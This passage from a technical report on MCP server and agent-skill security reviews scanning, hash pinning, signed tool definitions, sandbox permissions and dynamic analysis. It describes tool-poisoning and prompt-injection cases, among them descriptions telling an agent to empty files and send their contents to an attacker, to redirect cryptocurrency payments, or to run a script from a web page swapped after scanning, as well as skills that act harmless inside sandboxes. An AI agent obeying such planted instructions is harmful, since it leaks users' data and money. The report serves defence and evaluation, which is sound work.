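Many systems treat an empty list of findings as permission to proceed. In DefenseClaw, the scanner passes its verdict to separate written rules that decide whether to admit a skill. An example in Cisco's *Scanner policies* admits a skill when the severity is "none" and the list of findings is empty. Separating the decision from the scan makes the decision easier to test, and Cisco recommends a test for each new admission rule. But a scanner that has lost all its detection rules could return the same empty list. The admission rules can detect this only if the verdict also identifies the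 detection rules and the files they covered.

### What a known-bad sample can prove

Users can test a scanner by giving it something that it should always flag. People have long tested antivirus products this way with the EICAR file, a harmless file that the products' makers agree to detect. Cisco's sample skills, listed in skills.sh's *skill-scanner*, include one called "eicar-test".

Something is wrong if the scanner does not flag the sample, but a flag shows only that the program is running and at least one rule works. SkillSpector lists 64 patterns, so a sample that triggers two of them provides no evidence about the other 62. An attacker who disabled one pattern at random would have about a 3 percent chance of choosing one of those two, and an attacker who knows the sample would avoid both.

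More samples help, but even 64 samples that together trigger every pattern would not reveal an exception that applies only to the attacker's skill, because all 64 would still produce alerts. The Trivy add-ons would probably have passed such a test too, since the real scan ran as usual after the theft.

Comparing hashes of the rules and exceptions detects changes that known-bad samples miss, if a separate program computes the hashes. The comparison doesn't show whether the scanner loads the files that the program hashed. Scanning a known-bad sample gives some evidence of that, so it makes sense to use both.

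### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows why a scanner's report on whether its own files are intact has little value. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two alterations. The first added a password he knew to the Unix login program when the compiler compiled it. The second added both alterations to any new copy of the compiler that it compiled.

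Thompson could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but using the altered compiler to build a new one from that source would produce another altered compiler. The login program's source was also clean. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and noted that the same attack could use any program that handles other programs.

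If an attacker has replaced the scanner's code, the new code can report the correct hash for rules that it no longer uses. Having the scanner scan itself does not help, because the altered code produces that verdict too. A different program, one the attacker has not changed, has to check the scanner.

That program could also be compromised, and so could whatever checks it. Users have to trust something, but independent checks make an attack harder because the attacker must defeat all of them. In 2009, David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation set out a way to use an independent check against Thompson's attack. The user builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. Under controlled conditions, the final program should be identical to the suspect compiler. If it isn't, someone may have altered the suspect compiler.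 The method fails only if the second compiler contains a matching alteration.

The Trivy case partly resembled Thompson's, since the malicious code entered while the release system was building the program and was not in the project's main source. Users who built Trivy from that source themselves were safe, because their own build tools did not add the malicious code.

Users of a hosted scanner cannot rebuild its program or hash its rules because they have no copy of either, so they must rely on the company's account of what ran. They can submit known samples to see if the verdicts change, but this would not reveal an exception for a tool they had never submitted.

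## Tools that change after they have been scanned

A scan result applies only to the version of the tool that was scanned. The publisher can change the tool the next day, and a user who relies on the old result may not notice. This helps attackers who know the scanner's rules but can't find wording that both passes the scan and influences the agent, because they can submit a harmless version and replace it later.

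### How often servers change

Besides scanning source code, Kraishan compared successive versions of servers in the official MCP registry. In August 2026 the registry held 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025, and 8,900 servers had more than one version. Of these servers, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or remote addresses between versions. The table shows the most common changes, and a server can appear in several rows.

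| What changed | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and found silent changes on 40.6 percent of the servers. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every rewritten description, even if the publisher only corrected the spelling. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description. These are also the registry's descriptions of whole servers, not the tool descriptions that the agent's model reads.

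The 370 servers that moved to another host under the same name are more worrying. An application that looks up the address by name will contact the new host, and MCP does not notify the user. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, such as a developer changing hosting companies, but the registry's data would look the same if an attacker had taken over the name. A server can also change hands without changing its address, and the comparison would not detect that.

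Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three quarters had changed within about a week. Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but that would be true only for users who installed a server on the day it appeared. If someone installs it a month later, most of the early corrections may already have been made.

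The registry stores no tool definitions, so these figures don't show how often publishers change the text that matters most for tool poisoning. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tool definitions directly by running 9,273 versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in each server's first version, 32.5 percent had changed by the latest version and 22.1 percent were gone. In the package histories, the most common type of change was a new tool description. The sample includes only servers that the researchers could run, which averaged 18 versions each, so the rate for all servers may be lower.

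### Unstable servers and serious weaknesses

Kraishan also had scan results for 6,699 of the servers with several versions. Among these, the odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent changes as for those without. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 10 percent of the servers without silent changes had such a finding (odds of 1 to 9), about 25 percent of the servers with silent changes would have one.

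This association does not show that the publishers who changed their servers were malicious. Most of the high-severity findings were about servers that accept unchecked network requests, usually by mistake. None were about tool poisoning, and some were false alarms.

The comparison does not adjust for the size or age of the code either. Kraishan found that larger and older projects had more high-severity findings, and these projects may also have had more chances to change. Kraishan attributes both unstable entries and weak code to careless development. If that is right, frequent changes could still help a reviewer decide which servers to inspect first, because anyone can count them without the source code.

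### How pinning works

Pinning a tool definition takes five steps:

1. **Put the definition in a standard form.** MCP servers send definitions as JSON, a text format in which the same content can appear with different spacing or with its fields in a different order. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, describe a standard form that removes the spacing between elements and sorts the fields by name. It does not alter the wording.
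2. **Compute the hash.** After the first step, two copies of the same definition have the same hash even if the server formatted them differently.
3. **Store the hash when the user approves the tool.** The program should keep the approved text too, because a hash can reveal that something changed but not what.
4. **Compare at each session.** Before any definition reaches the model, the program repeats the first two steps on what the server has sent and compares the result with the stored hash.
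5. **Ask again on change.** If the hashes differ, the program withholds the tool and shows the user the old and new text. It replaces the stored hash only if the user approves.

For example, a server might send the cups-to-grams tool's definition in either of these forms:

`{"name": "convert", "description": "Converts cups to grams."}`

`{"description":"Converts cups to grams.", "name":"convert"}`

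If tool definitions were not converted to a standard form before hashing, equivalent definitions would have different hashes and the user would get a pointless warning. The standard form does not reorder lists, so if the whole manifest were hashed, a server that returned the same tools in a different order would still trigger an alarm. It is therefore safer to hash each tool separately.

The hash must cover everything the model reads from the server, including the description of each argument and any general instructions. The program must also tie the user's approval to the hash. Cursor made the mistake of tying it only to a name (CVE-2025-54136).

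Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that applies this approach. The program sits between the AI application and the server, and blocks everything from a new server until the user has reviewed it. After that, it blocks any tool whose description or arguments change, and blocks the whole server if the server's general instructions change.

A scanner placed between the server and the model checks the same text that it passes to the model. By contrast, `mcp-scan scan` runs only when the user starts it, according to Invariant Labs' *Scanning with mcp-scan scan*, so a poisoned definition could reach the model between scans. A server can also return one manifest to a scanner and another to the application.

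*MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, noted in March 2026 that the protocol had no built-in way to verify that a tool had not changed since its approval. Shaikh and Montaruli had reported the problem to the project's maintainers, who left it to the application to handle changed tools.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that the definition hasn't changed since the user approved it, but the approved text could have been harmful from the start. If a user approves the kitchen-scale tool without noticing the request to recommend a brand, the pinned definition will still contain that request.

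A matching hash also does not prove that the server behaves as it did before. A publisher can change the server's code to send copies of the invoices elsewhere without changing the invoice tool's description. In the experiments by King and colleagues, 52 of the 82 malicious alterations left the manifest unchanged, so pinning the definitions would have detected none of those 52.

Users can prevent some changes after a scan if the server runs on their own computer, by pinning the package that contains its code to a fixed version. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes research by Noma Security, which warns that a server set to use the latest version can fetch a new package every time an agent loads it. Pinning prevents those updates, and checking the package's hash also detects a replacement with the same version number. But pinning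 also blocks security fixes until the user approves them.

This does not work for a remote server, because the user never receives its code. Kraishan recommends pinning the host's name instead. That would have revealed the 370 moves, but it would not reveal new code on the same host.

### A skill that relied on a changing web page

Noma considers skills more resistant to later changes than MCP servers, because skills are usually files that users update by hand. An experiment by the security firm AIR in June 2026 showed an exception. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AIR published a skill presented as a way to build web pages with one of Google's design tools. The maintainers of a popular skill collection accepted it, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated it safe.

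The skill told the agent to follow setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled. During the scans, the link led to genuine documentation. After many users had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

The scanners correctly found no malicious code in the files, but a "safe" verdict implied that the files alone determined what the agent would do. AIR could change the page, and therefore the program the agent ran, at any time. A dishonest publisher could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems, within each agent's permissions.

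Pinning the skill would not have helped, because the instructions were on a separate page that could change while the skill's files stayed the same. A pin could have covered the instructions if the skill had included a copy of them, or if the agent's software had stored a hash of the page and refused any other version. Either method would also have to cover any programs the instructions told the agent to download.

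AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody has independently confirmed this. AIR counted agents by the email addresses that the script sent back, and one person may run several agents. The firm was also launching a marketplace for vetted skills, so it had a commercial reason to present the danger as large. The weakness in the scanners is the same however many agents the skill reached.

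The owner of an outside page can also change without the skill's publisher doing anything. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR later found 925 skills that relied on dead links. It registered the abandoned addresses and says this gave it control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, and this figure too comes from AIR. But an honest publisher who lets a web address expire could plausibly expose users this way, and checking for malicious intent would not reveal the problem.

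Real attackers have also changed skills after publication. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that researchers at Zenity Labs had found a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Because the skills themselves changed, a user who had pinned a harmless version could have detected the change before accepting an update. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills from distribution, but users had to delete installed copies themselves.

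### The work of approving changes

Pinning only helps if someone reads the changes before approving them. In Kraishan's figures, the 8,900 servers with several versions had 16,627 changes between them, and the other 12,743 servers in the registry had none. That averages about 77 changes per 100 servers, which gives a rough estimate of the work for an organisation with that many.

The estimate assumes that the organisation's servers change as often as those in the registry, that the average server had been listed for 5.5 months (half the period covered), and that someone spends ten minutes reviewing each change separately. The second row shows the result if all 100 servers publish several versions, which may be more realistic for an organisation that chooses well-maintained software.

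| The organisation's 100 servers | Servers that change | Changes in 5.5 months | Changes a month | Hours of review a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the registry | 21 | 77 | 14 | 2.3 |
| All have several versions | 51 | 187 | 34 | 5.7 |

One person could do this, but some servers are far from the average. One server in the registry had published 1,159 versions, and an organisation that used a few such servers might get many more alerts. One review could also cover several changes in the same release, which would reduce the work.

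The estimate leaves out tool definitions, which pinning mainly checks. If 100 servers each started with ten tools and changed like those in the study by Liu and colleagues, about 325 of the original 1,000 tools would have changed by the latest version and 221 would be gone. MCP was about 20 months old when the study appeared, so that is an average of at least 16 changed tools a month. The number of alerts would be higher, because a tool that changed three times counts only once and the figure excludes new tools.

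Legitimate changes can also look suspicious. Liu and colleagues used a language model to simulate realistic updates to tools. One update changed the description of a train-ticket tool's departure-station argument to mention another tool that looks up station codes. This helps the agent, but a reviewer has to work out that it is not an attempt to redirect the agent. Some of the false alarms in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests had the same cause.

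The total review time also depends on who reviews the changes. Suppose 200 employees each use ten of the 100 servers. With the registry's mix, each employee would see 1.4 changes a month, but together they would make 280 reviews. These would take about 47 hours, compared with 2.3 if each change were reviewed once. Trail of Bits warns that frequent alerts will lead users to miss signs of an attack or turn off the protection, and recommends central review by security engineers when servers change often. With central review, however, one mistaken approval exposes everyone who uses the server.

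An organisation could save time by approving some kinds of change automatically and reading others closely. Moves to another host are good candidates for close reading because they are rare, accounting for about 2 of the 77 changes in the first row. But if the organisation automatically approved every small edit to a description, an attacker who knew this would make the malicious change as a small edit.

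### Signed definitions

Pinning cannot show whether the first version came from the right publisher. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that would address this with digital signatures. The publisher signs each tool definition with a private key, and the application checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed definition includes the description, the input and output schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.

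An attacker might copy a well-known company's document scanner, including its name and description. An application that uses pinning would treat the copy as a new tool and store its hash once the user approved it. With signed definitions, the application could reject the copy because the attacker does not have the company's private key.

A signature alone does not detect every unwelcome change, because the publisher can also sign a malicious update. ETDI therefore adds a form of pinning. It stores a hash of the approved definition and asks the user to approve the tool again when the definition or its version changes. Signatures on old versions remain valid, and ETDI lets each application decide whether to allow, warn about or block those versions. An application that allows them could accept one with a known flaw.

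| | Pinning | Signed definitions with stored approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a changed definition | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the publisher at first use | No | Yes, if the application has the right public key |
| Detects new code behind the same definition | No | Not reliably |
| Shows that the text is harmless | No | No |
| Who must adopt it | The user or the application's maker | Publishers, application makers and whoever distributes the keys |

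ETDI is meant to detect some changes to a tool's behaviour that leave its definition the same. It does this by including a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests the server accepts and the responses it returns. The hash would change if the contract added a new type of request. But in one of the paper's examples, a wallpaper tool secretly starts uploading the user's financial documents, and its publisher could add that behaviour without changing the contract.

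ETDI's claim to prevent tool poisoning is also narrower than it sounds, because Bhatt and colleagues use the term for a malicious tool that poses as a trusted one. Signatures can make that impersonation much harder, but a publisher can still sign, under its own name, a description that contains harmful instructions. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published the exact bytes, but not what those bytes do when run.

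Signatures would be more useful with a public record of changes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a version of ETDI in which a registry stores the publishers' public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes. Kraishan recommends that the official registry keep a history of tool definitions and let applications compare versions automatically. Outside researchers could then measure how often definitions change, and one organisation's review of a new version could help others that use the same tool.

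The main obstacle to ETDI is that many people would have to cooperate. Publishers would have to protect their keys and sign every release, application makers would have to add the checks, and someone would have to tell applications which key belongs to which publisher. By contrast, a user can install Trail of Bits' program today without any change to the server or the application. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a later proposal for verifying servers before an application admits them, has a companion proposal to the MCP project.

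Until most publishers sign their tool definitions, an application that refuses unsigned tools will reject many honest publishers. If it accepts unsigned tools, an attacker can avoid the check by leaving out the signature.

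## Checking what a tool can do instead of what its author intends

Pinning and signatures can show who published a tool and whether its definition has changed, but the tool can still do anything that its code and the user's computer allow. An operating system can limit this directly by refusing to open a file or a network connection for the tool, regardless of who wrote it or why.

### A tool with no network access

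Suppose the tool that converts cups to grams runs on the user's own computer and declares that it needs no network access. A scanner could compare this declaration with the description and the code, but a publisher who knew the scanner's rules could rewrite both until they passed.

Suppose the user's software also runs the tool in a container whose firewall blocks every outgoing connection. If the code tries to send the user's recipes to another company, the connection fails. Rewording the description doesn't help the publisher, because the firewall does not use it. Knowing the firewall's rules doesn't help either, so the block meets Kerckhoffs's standard. To get around the block, the publisher would need a flaw in the container software or a way to change its settings.

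The block still leaves some attacks open. The tool's description still reaches the agent's model, and it could contain instructions to recommend a brand of kitchen scale, or to send the recipes with a different tool that has network access, much as Invariant's malicious server interfered with a trusted email tool. The block also works only for tools that run on the user's computer. A remote tool runs on the publisher's computer, which the user cannot put in a container, and anything the agent passes to the tool has already left the user's computer.

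The bakery's invoice tool is harder to restrict because it needs the network to do its job. The protection then depends on how narrow the permission is:

| What the system allows | Can the tool email customers? | Can it send copies to Northfield? |
|---|---|---|
| No connections | No | No |
| Any connection | Yes | Yes |
| Only the bakery's mail server | Yes | Yes, by email |
| Only the mail server, and only approved recipients | Yes | Only if the owner approves Northfield |

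An ordinary firewall can enforce the first three rules. The last rule needs a program that checks each email's recipient, because every message goes through the same mail server.

The last rule does not require anyone to judge the publisher's intent. The baker who pays Northfield to keep the accounts approves the address, while the florist who has never heard of Northfield can refuse it. But the rule protects only owners who check before they approve, and it does not cover harm that needs no extra permission. For example, the tool could put its publisher's bank details on the invoices and email them to the right customers.

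A dishonest publisher could also ask for more access than the tool needs. The converter's publisher might request network access "to update the conversion tables", and some users would agree. Unlike a hidden instruction, though, this request is easy for a reviewer to see and question.

### Enforced permissions for MCP servers

*AgentBound* presents a system that enforces permissions for MCP servers much as Android does for phone apps. Each server comes with a file that lists the general permissions it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and internet hosts. The system then runs the server in a container that allows nothing else. Developers do not have to change their servers.

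In the paper's main example, an agent uses one server to read files and another to fetch web pages. A poisoned description contains instructions to empty each file after reading it and send the contents to an attacker's website. Even if the model follows them, both actions fail because the folder is read-only and the second server can reach only the documentation site the user approved.

The researchers first tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal a login key. Without restrictions, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With file access restricted too, it could not read the key.

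They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight, could stop parts of a combined attack on another, and failed to stop the attacks on the other five. It stopped a map server and a weather server that secretly switched to a different internet address. It did not stop a clock server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server, because the clock server did nothing outside its permissions and the payment server was allowed to make payments. It also did not stop an attack through a flaw in a server's database queries, because the server needed the database for its normal work.

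Fourteen servers are too few to estimate how often AgentBound would stop attacks in general. The researchers also wrote or checked the permission files by hand, so the test shows what AgentBound can do when the permissions are right.

To test whether software could write these files, the researchers had language models generate them for 296 popular servers, then asked the developers of 96 to check the results. Most did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9 percent corresponds to developers accepting 17 files and rejecting 4. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 files exactly matched the ones the researchers had written by hand. The other 20 contained 29 errors, of which 23 were missing permissions and 6 were unnecessary ones. A missing permission can stop part of a server from working, while an unnecessary one gives an attacker more access.

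According to the generated files, 83.1 percent of the 296 servers need outgoing network access. Most servers are therefore more like the invoice tool than the converter, and their users would have to decide which hosts to allow.

The container adds little delay. In tests on two computers, it added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time. After that, common operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average. These figures exclude the time to download and install the server.

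AgentBound installs a server's package before it turns on the network restrictions, because installation needs the network. A package that runs malicious code during installation might therefore send data out. Preparing the package in a separate container with no access to the user's files would reduce this risk. AgentBound also depends on Docker, which runs the containers, so an attacker who found a flaw in Docker could escape the restrictions.

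### An auditor tested on nine servers

An auditor can help users decide which permissions to grant by reporting what a server can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an auditor with two parts. The static part searches source code and tool descriptions for signs of powerful operations, such as running commands or writing files. The other part runs the server in an isolated sandbox, sends it hostile inputs and records what it does. The auditor then suggests restrictions, such as making a folder read-only.

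In tests on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static part detected risky capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers. The sandbox runs detected them in all nine.

The static part does not yet support JavaScript, so its result of 0 out of 7 does not show that capabilities are harder to find in that language. It still gave all seven servers a risk score of 0.0 instead of recording that it had not analysed them.

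The sandbox result is encouraging but weak evidence. Nine detections out of nine are consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 66 percent, and two out of two are consistent with a rate as low as 16 percent. Every server in the test also had risky capabilities, so an auditor that flagged every server would have done equally well.

The sandbox part may not distinguish servers well. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although one had malicious tools and another only had outdated packages. The auditor may have been responding mainly to something that all five do in normal operation. A test on ordinary JavaScript servers would show whether this is true.

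Huang and colleagues also ran the static part on 491 examples of tool poisoning, and it detected 367 of them (74.7 percent). They report 100 percent detection when "capability indicators" are present, but that is nearly circular, since the auditor looks for those indicators. The static part rated none of the examples above medium risk. One suggested use is an automated check that rejects a server only if its risk is critical, and that check would have let all 491 through.

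An auditor only has to find a capability once to inform the user, but an attacker who knows the auditor's patterns may be able to hide the capability. Enforcement does not depend on the auditor finding it, so if the auditor misses the converter's code for sending recipes, the firewall still blocks the connection.

### Predicting which honest tools bring in outside text

Tools written by honest authors can also expose an agent to attack. A tool that fetches web pages gives the agent's model text written by strangers, who can include instructions to the model. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

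*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPSEC, a system that predicts from tool definitions alone which tools have this weakness. "No-box" means that the analyst has neither the code nor permission to test the running server. This situation is common, as 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16 percent) listed a remote address but no package or source code.

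MCPSEC works in two stages:

1. A language model lists where a tool's data might come from and what the tool might do with it. An ordinary program assembles these guesses into possible paths from an outside source to the agent's model.
2. The language model rates each path by whether a stranger could control the source, whether the text would arrive intact, whether the tool's output has room for instructions, and whether anything would filter them out. If a path looks vulnerable, the model describes a possible attack for someone with access to test later.

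A tool that merges proposed changes to a software project may return the title of each proposal. MCPSEC examined the returned fields separately and identified the titles as text that other users could write. A simpler agent with the same information tended to treat such operations as trusted exchanges with the hosting service.

Zhang and colleagues tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers and confirmed by controlled experiments that 95 were vulnerable. They counted a tool as vulnerable if a stranger's text could reach the model in a form that could carry instructions, whether or not a particular model would follow them. MCPSEC found 94 of the 95 (98.9 percent), while the simpler agent found 81 (85.3 percent). The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server.

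The recall is less impressive than it looks because MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools. Flagging 143 tools at random would have found about 77 of the 95. The precision is at least 66 percent (94 of 143) but could be higher, since the other 82 tools are not known to be safe. The researchers could not test some of them for ethical or practical reasons.

They also read the source code of all 143 flagged tools and judged 35 of the predicted attacks (24.5 percent) implausible. The tools often discarded the dangerous text during normal operation, for example by returning only a count or an identifier. Of the 143 tools, 132 had no deliberate defences.

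MCPSEC can do this because it assumes that the server is honest and its description is true. An honest publisher has reason to say that a tool searches the web, because the agent uses descriptions to select tools. Any program that searches the web must bring in outside text, however the publisher wrote the code. But a description does not imply malice in this way, as the two bakery cases show.

Unlike a malicious publisher, an attacker who puts instructions on a web page does not write the search tool's description, so knowing how MCPSEC works does not let them change its verdict. They could still use MCPSEC to look for tools worth attacking.

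The study did not test MCPSEC on malicious servers or compare it directly with a scanner that looks for malice. A dishonest publisher could defeat MCPSEC by leaving any mention of the web out of a tool's description. A user can act on a warning about an honestly described tool without distrusting its publisher, for example by not letting the agent read strangers' web pages and send private email in the same session. Developers can reduce the exposure by making tools return less text. A tool that counts the messages in an inbox should return only the number.

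### Running a skill and following the data

SkillDetonate, which runs skills to see what they do, does not rely on the publisher's honesty. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, explain how it works:

1. An agent follows the skill's instructions in a sandbox. If the skill creates further instructions while it runs, the agent receives those too.
2. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as one containing a login key, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the real contents.
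3. The system tracks the marked data through files, programs and the agent's messages. Once a program has read marked data, everything it writes afterwards also counts as marked, even if it has encrypted the data.
4. SkillDetonate reports the skill if marked data goes to an internet address that is not on an approved list. It also reports skills that write outside approved folders or install programs from untrusted sources.

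The approved list serves the same purpose as the baker's list of recipients. If an honest skill sends confidential documents to an archive, SkillDetonate will report the skill until someone approves the archive's address.

Ji and colleagues tested the system on 450 malicious and 150 harmless items from a benchmark, including original and disguised versions of the same skills. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and asked the same agent software simply to judge whether each skill was malicious.

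| System | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without tracking data | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without running newly created instructions | 74.7% | 0.7% |
| Agent asked for its opinion | 62.0% | 14.0% |

Tracking the data hardly affected how many malicious skills the system caught, but it cut false alarms from 16 to 2 percent. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the network, and tracking shows whether a skill sends the file's contents over the network.

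The 87 percent detection rate mentioned earlier comes from a second test, on 622 skills that real attackers had published, and is an average across the original and disguised versions. The detection rate of the best static scanner in the study fell from 99 percent on the original skills to 10 percent on the disguised ones.

The disguises were designed to defeat scanners that read a skill's files, so SkillDetonate's steady results do not show how it would do against attackers who had studied SkillDetonate. It also caught 89.3 percent of attacks disguised by a separate method, but that method was not designed to defeat SkillDetonate either.

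Ji and colleagues used 622 of the 703 real skills in Guo and colleagues' collection. They left out the other 81 because they could not reproduce the harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox, for example when a skill needed a different operating system. If all 81 counted as misses, recall on the original versions would fall from 87.6 to about 78 percent. The lower figure may be closer to what a marketplace would see if it used the same sandbox for every skill.

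The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only three false alarms, all on benchmark skills. If the rate were still 2 percent on a real marketplace where 1 percent of skills were malicious, and the system caught 87 percent of those, about 3 in 10 flags would be correct. That would be much better than the roughly 1 in 28 calculated earlier for Cisco's pattern rules, although the two figures come from different tests.

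Each skill took about 153 seconds to test, compared with 21 seconds for the static scanner. At that speed, one machine would need about four months to test the 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*, and 100 machines would need a little over a day. A marketplace could afford this, but repeating it after every update would add to the cost.

### Behaviour that does not appear during the test

A sandbox run can show that a skill did something harmful, but a run in which nothing harmful happens does not show that the skill is safe. Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained instructions that the test agent read but did not follow. A user's agent may run a different model that does follow them. The result therefore depends on the test agent as well as the skill, and a cautious agent can make a dangerous skill look harmless.

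Other skills did nothing because they needed a working website, an account or an access key that the sandbox did not have. A few ran longer than the 15-minute limit. A more realistic sandbox would catch some of these.

Chance matters too, because an agent may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. If a skill causes harm in 1 run out of 20, a single run has a 95 percent chance of missing it. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once:

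1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

At 153 seconds each, these runs would take about two and a half hours for one skill. Even this estimate assumes that every run is equally likely to reveal the harm. A skill might do harm only after a certain date or only to users at a particular company, so a thousand identical runs could all look harmless.

A malicious skill may also try to detect the sandbox and act harmless there, as ordinary malware sometimes does. Ji and colleagues suggest varying the test environment, imitating outside services and training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, but they acknowledge that these measures can only reduce the problem. A sandbox run would probably also have found nothing wrong with the AIR skill before AIR changed its web page.

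Some harms leave nothing for this kind of system to detect. When the kitchen-scale tool recommends a brand, for example, it sends no secrets anywhere and changes no files. Ji and colleagues excluded from their benchmark any attacks that work by persuading the user.

Permissions still apply after testing ends. If a skill waits a month before trying to send a login key to an unknown address, a sandbox run today will miss it, but a network rule can still block the connection. A marketplace can propose permissions based on the addresses and files the skill uses during a sandbox run, but they will be too strict if the run misses a legitimate feature.

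### What official guidance recommends

The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, recommends that organisations isolate each tool with the operating system's security features and explicitly deny access to files and networks that a server does not need. It also recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that allows connections only to specified addresses. Limits like these would stop the converter from sending recipes.

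The guidance also asks organisations to:

- **Separate tools by the data they handle.** A public weather tool should not share an environment with tools that read health records, and servers that process private data should preferably run locally.
- **Check what passes between tools.** Each tool should validate its inputs, and the next program should treat the output as untrusted, even if the tool has already passed a review.
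- **Sign messages.** Signatures and expiry times make it harder for an attacker to alter a message or send an old one again.
- **Keep records.** Logs should show every tool call, its exact arguments and who made it. An organisation should also keep a list of its servers and their versions so that it can fix known flaws quickly.

Logs can help investigators find out what a malicious server received, but they do not prevent the first theft. They may also contain private data from the tool call arguments, so they need protection.

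The NSA also recommends scanning, but it wants organisations to search their own networks for MCP servers that are vulnerable, unauthorised or open to anyone without a login. This serves a different purpose from scanning tool descriptions.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, gives similar advice in *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025). The guide covers sandboxing, minimal permissions, checks on identity and authority, and human oversight. It also recommends a formal process for finding and approving servers. According to SC Media, the guide's main principles are to understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour, and monitor it continuously while it runs.

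OWASP is also preparing a list of the ten main MCP risks, now in a trial version. Besides tool poisoning, the list includes permissions that grow over time, missing logs, and "shadow" servers that staff set up without approval. Growing permissions can undo the protection in the invoice example. If the baker removes the limit on recipients to fix a delivery problem and forgets to restore it, the tool can send copies to Northfield again.

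Neither NSA nor OWASP measures how much its advice reduces successful attacks, so the evidence for particular controls still comes from small tests such as AgentBound's. Organisations also need a way to apply the controls across different agents. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points at which an agent platform must let a separate policy program check and control the agent's actions. An organisation could write a rule about approved recipients once and enforce it on every platform that supports the standard.
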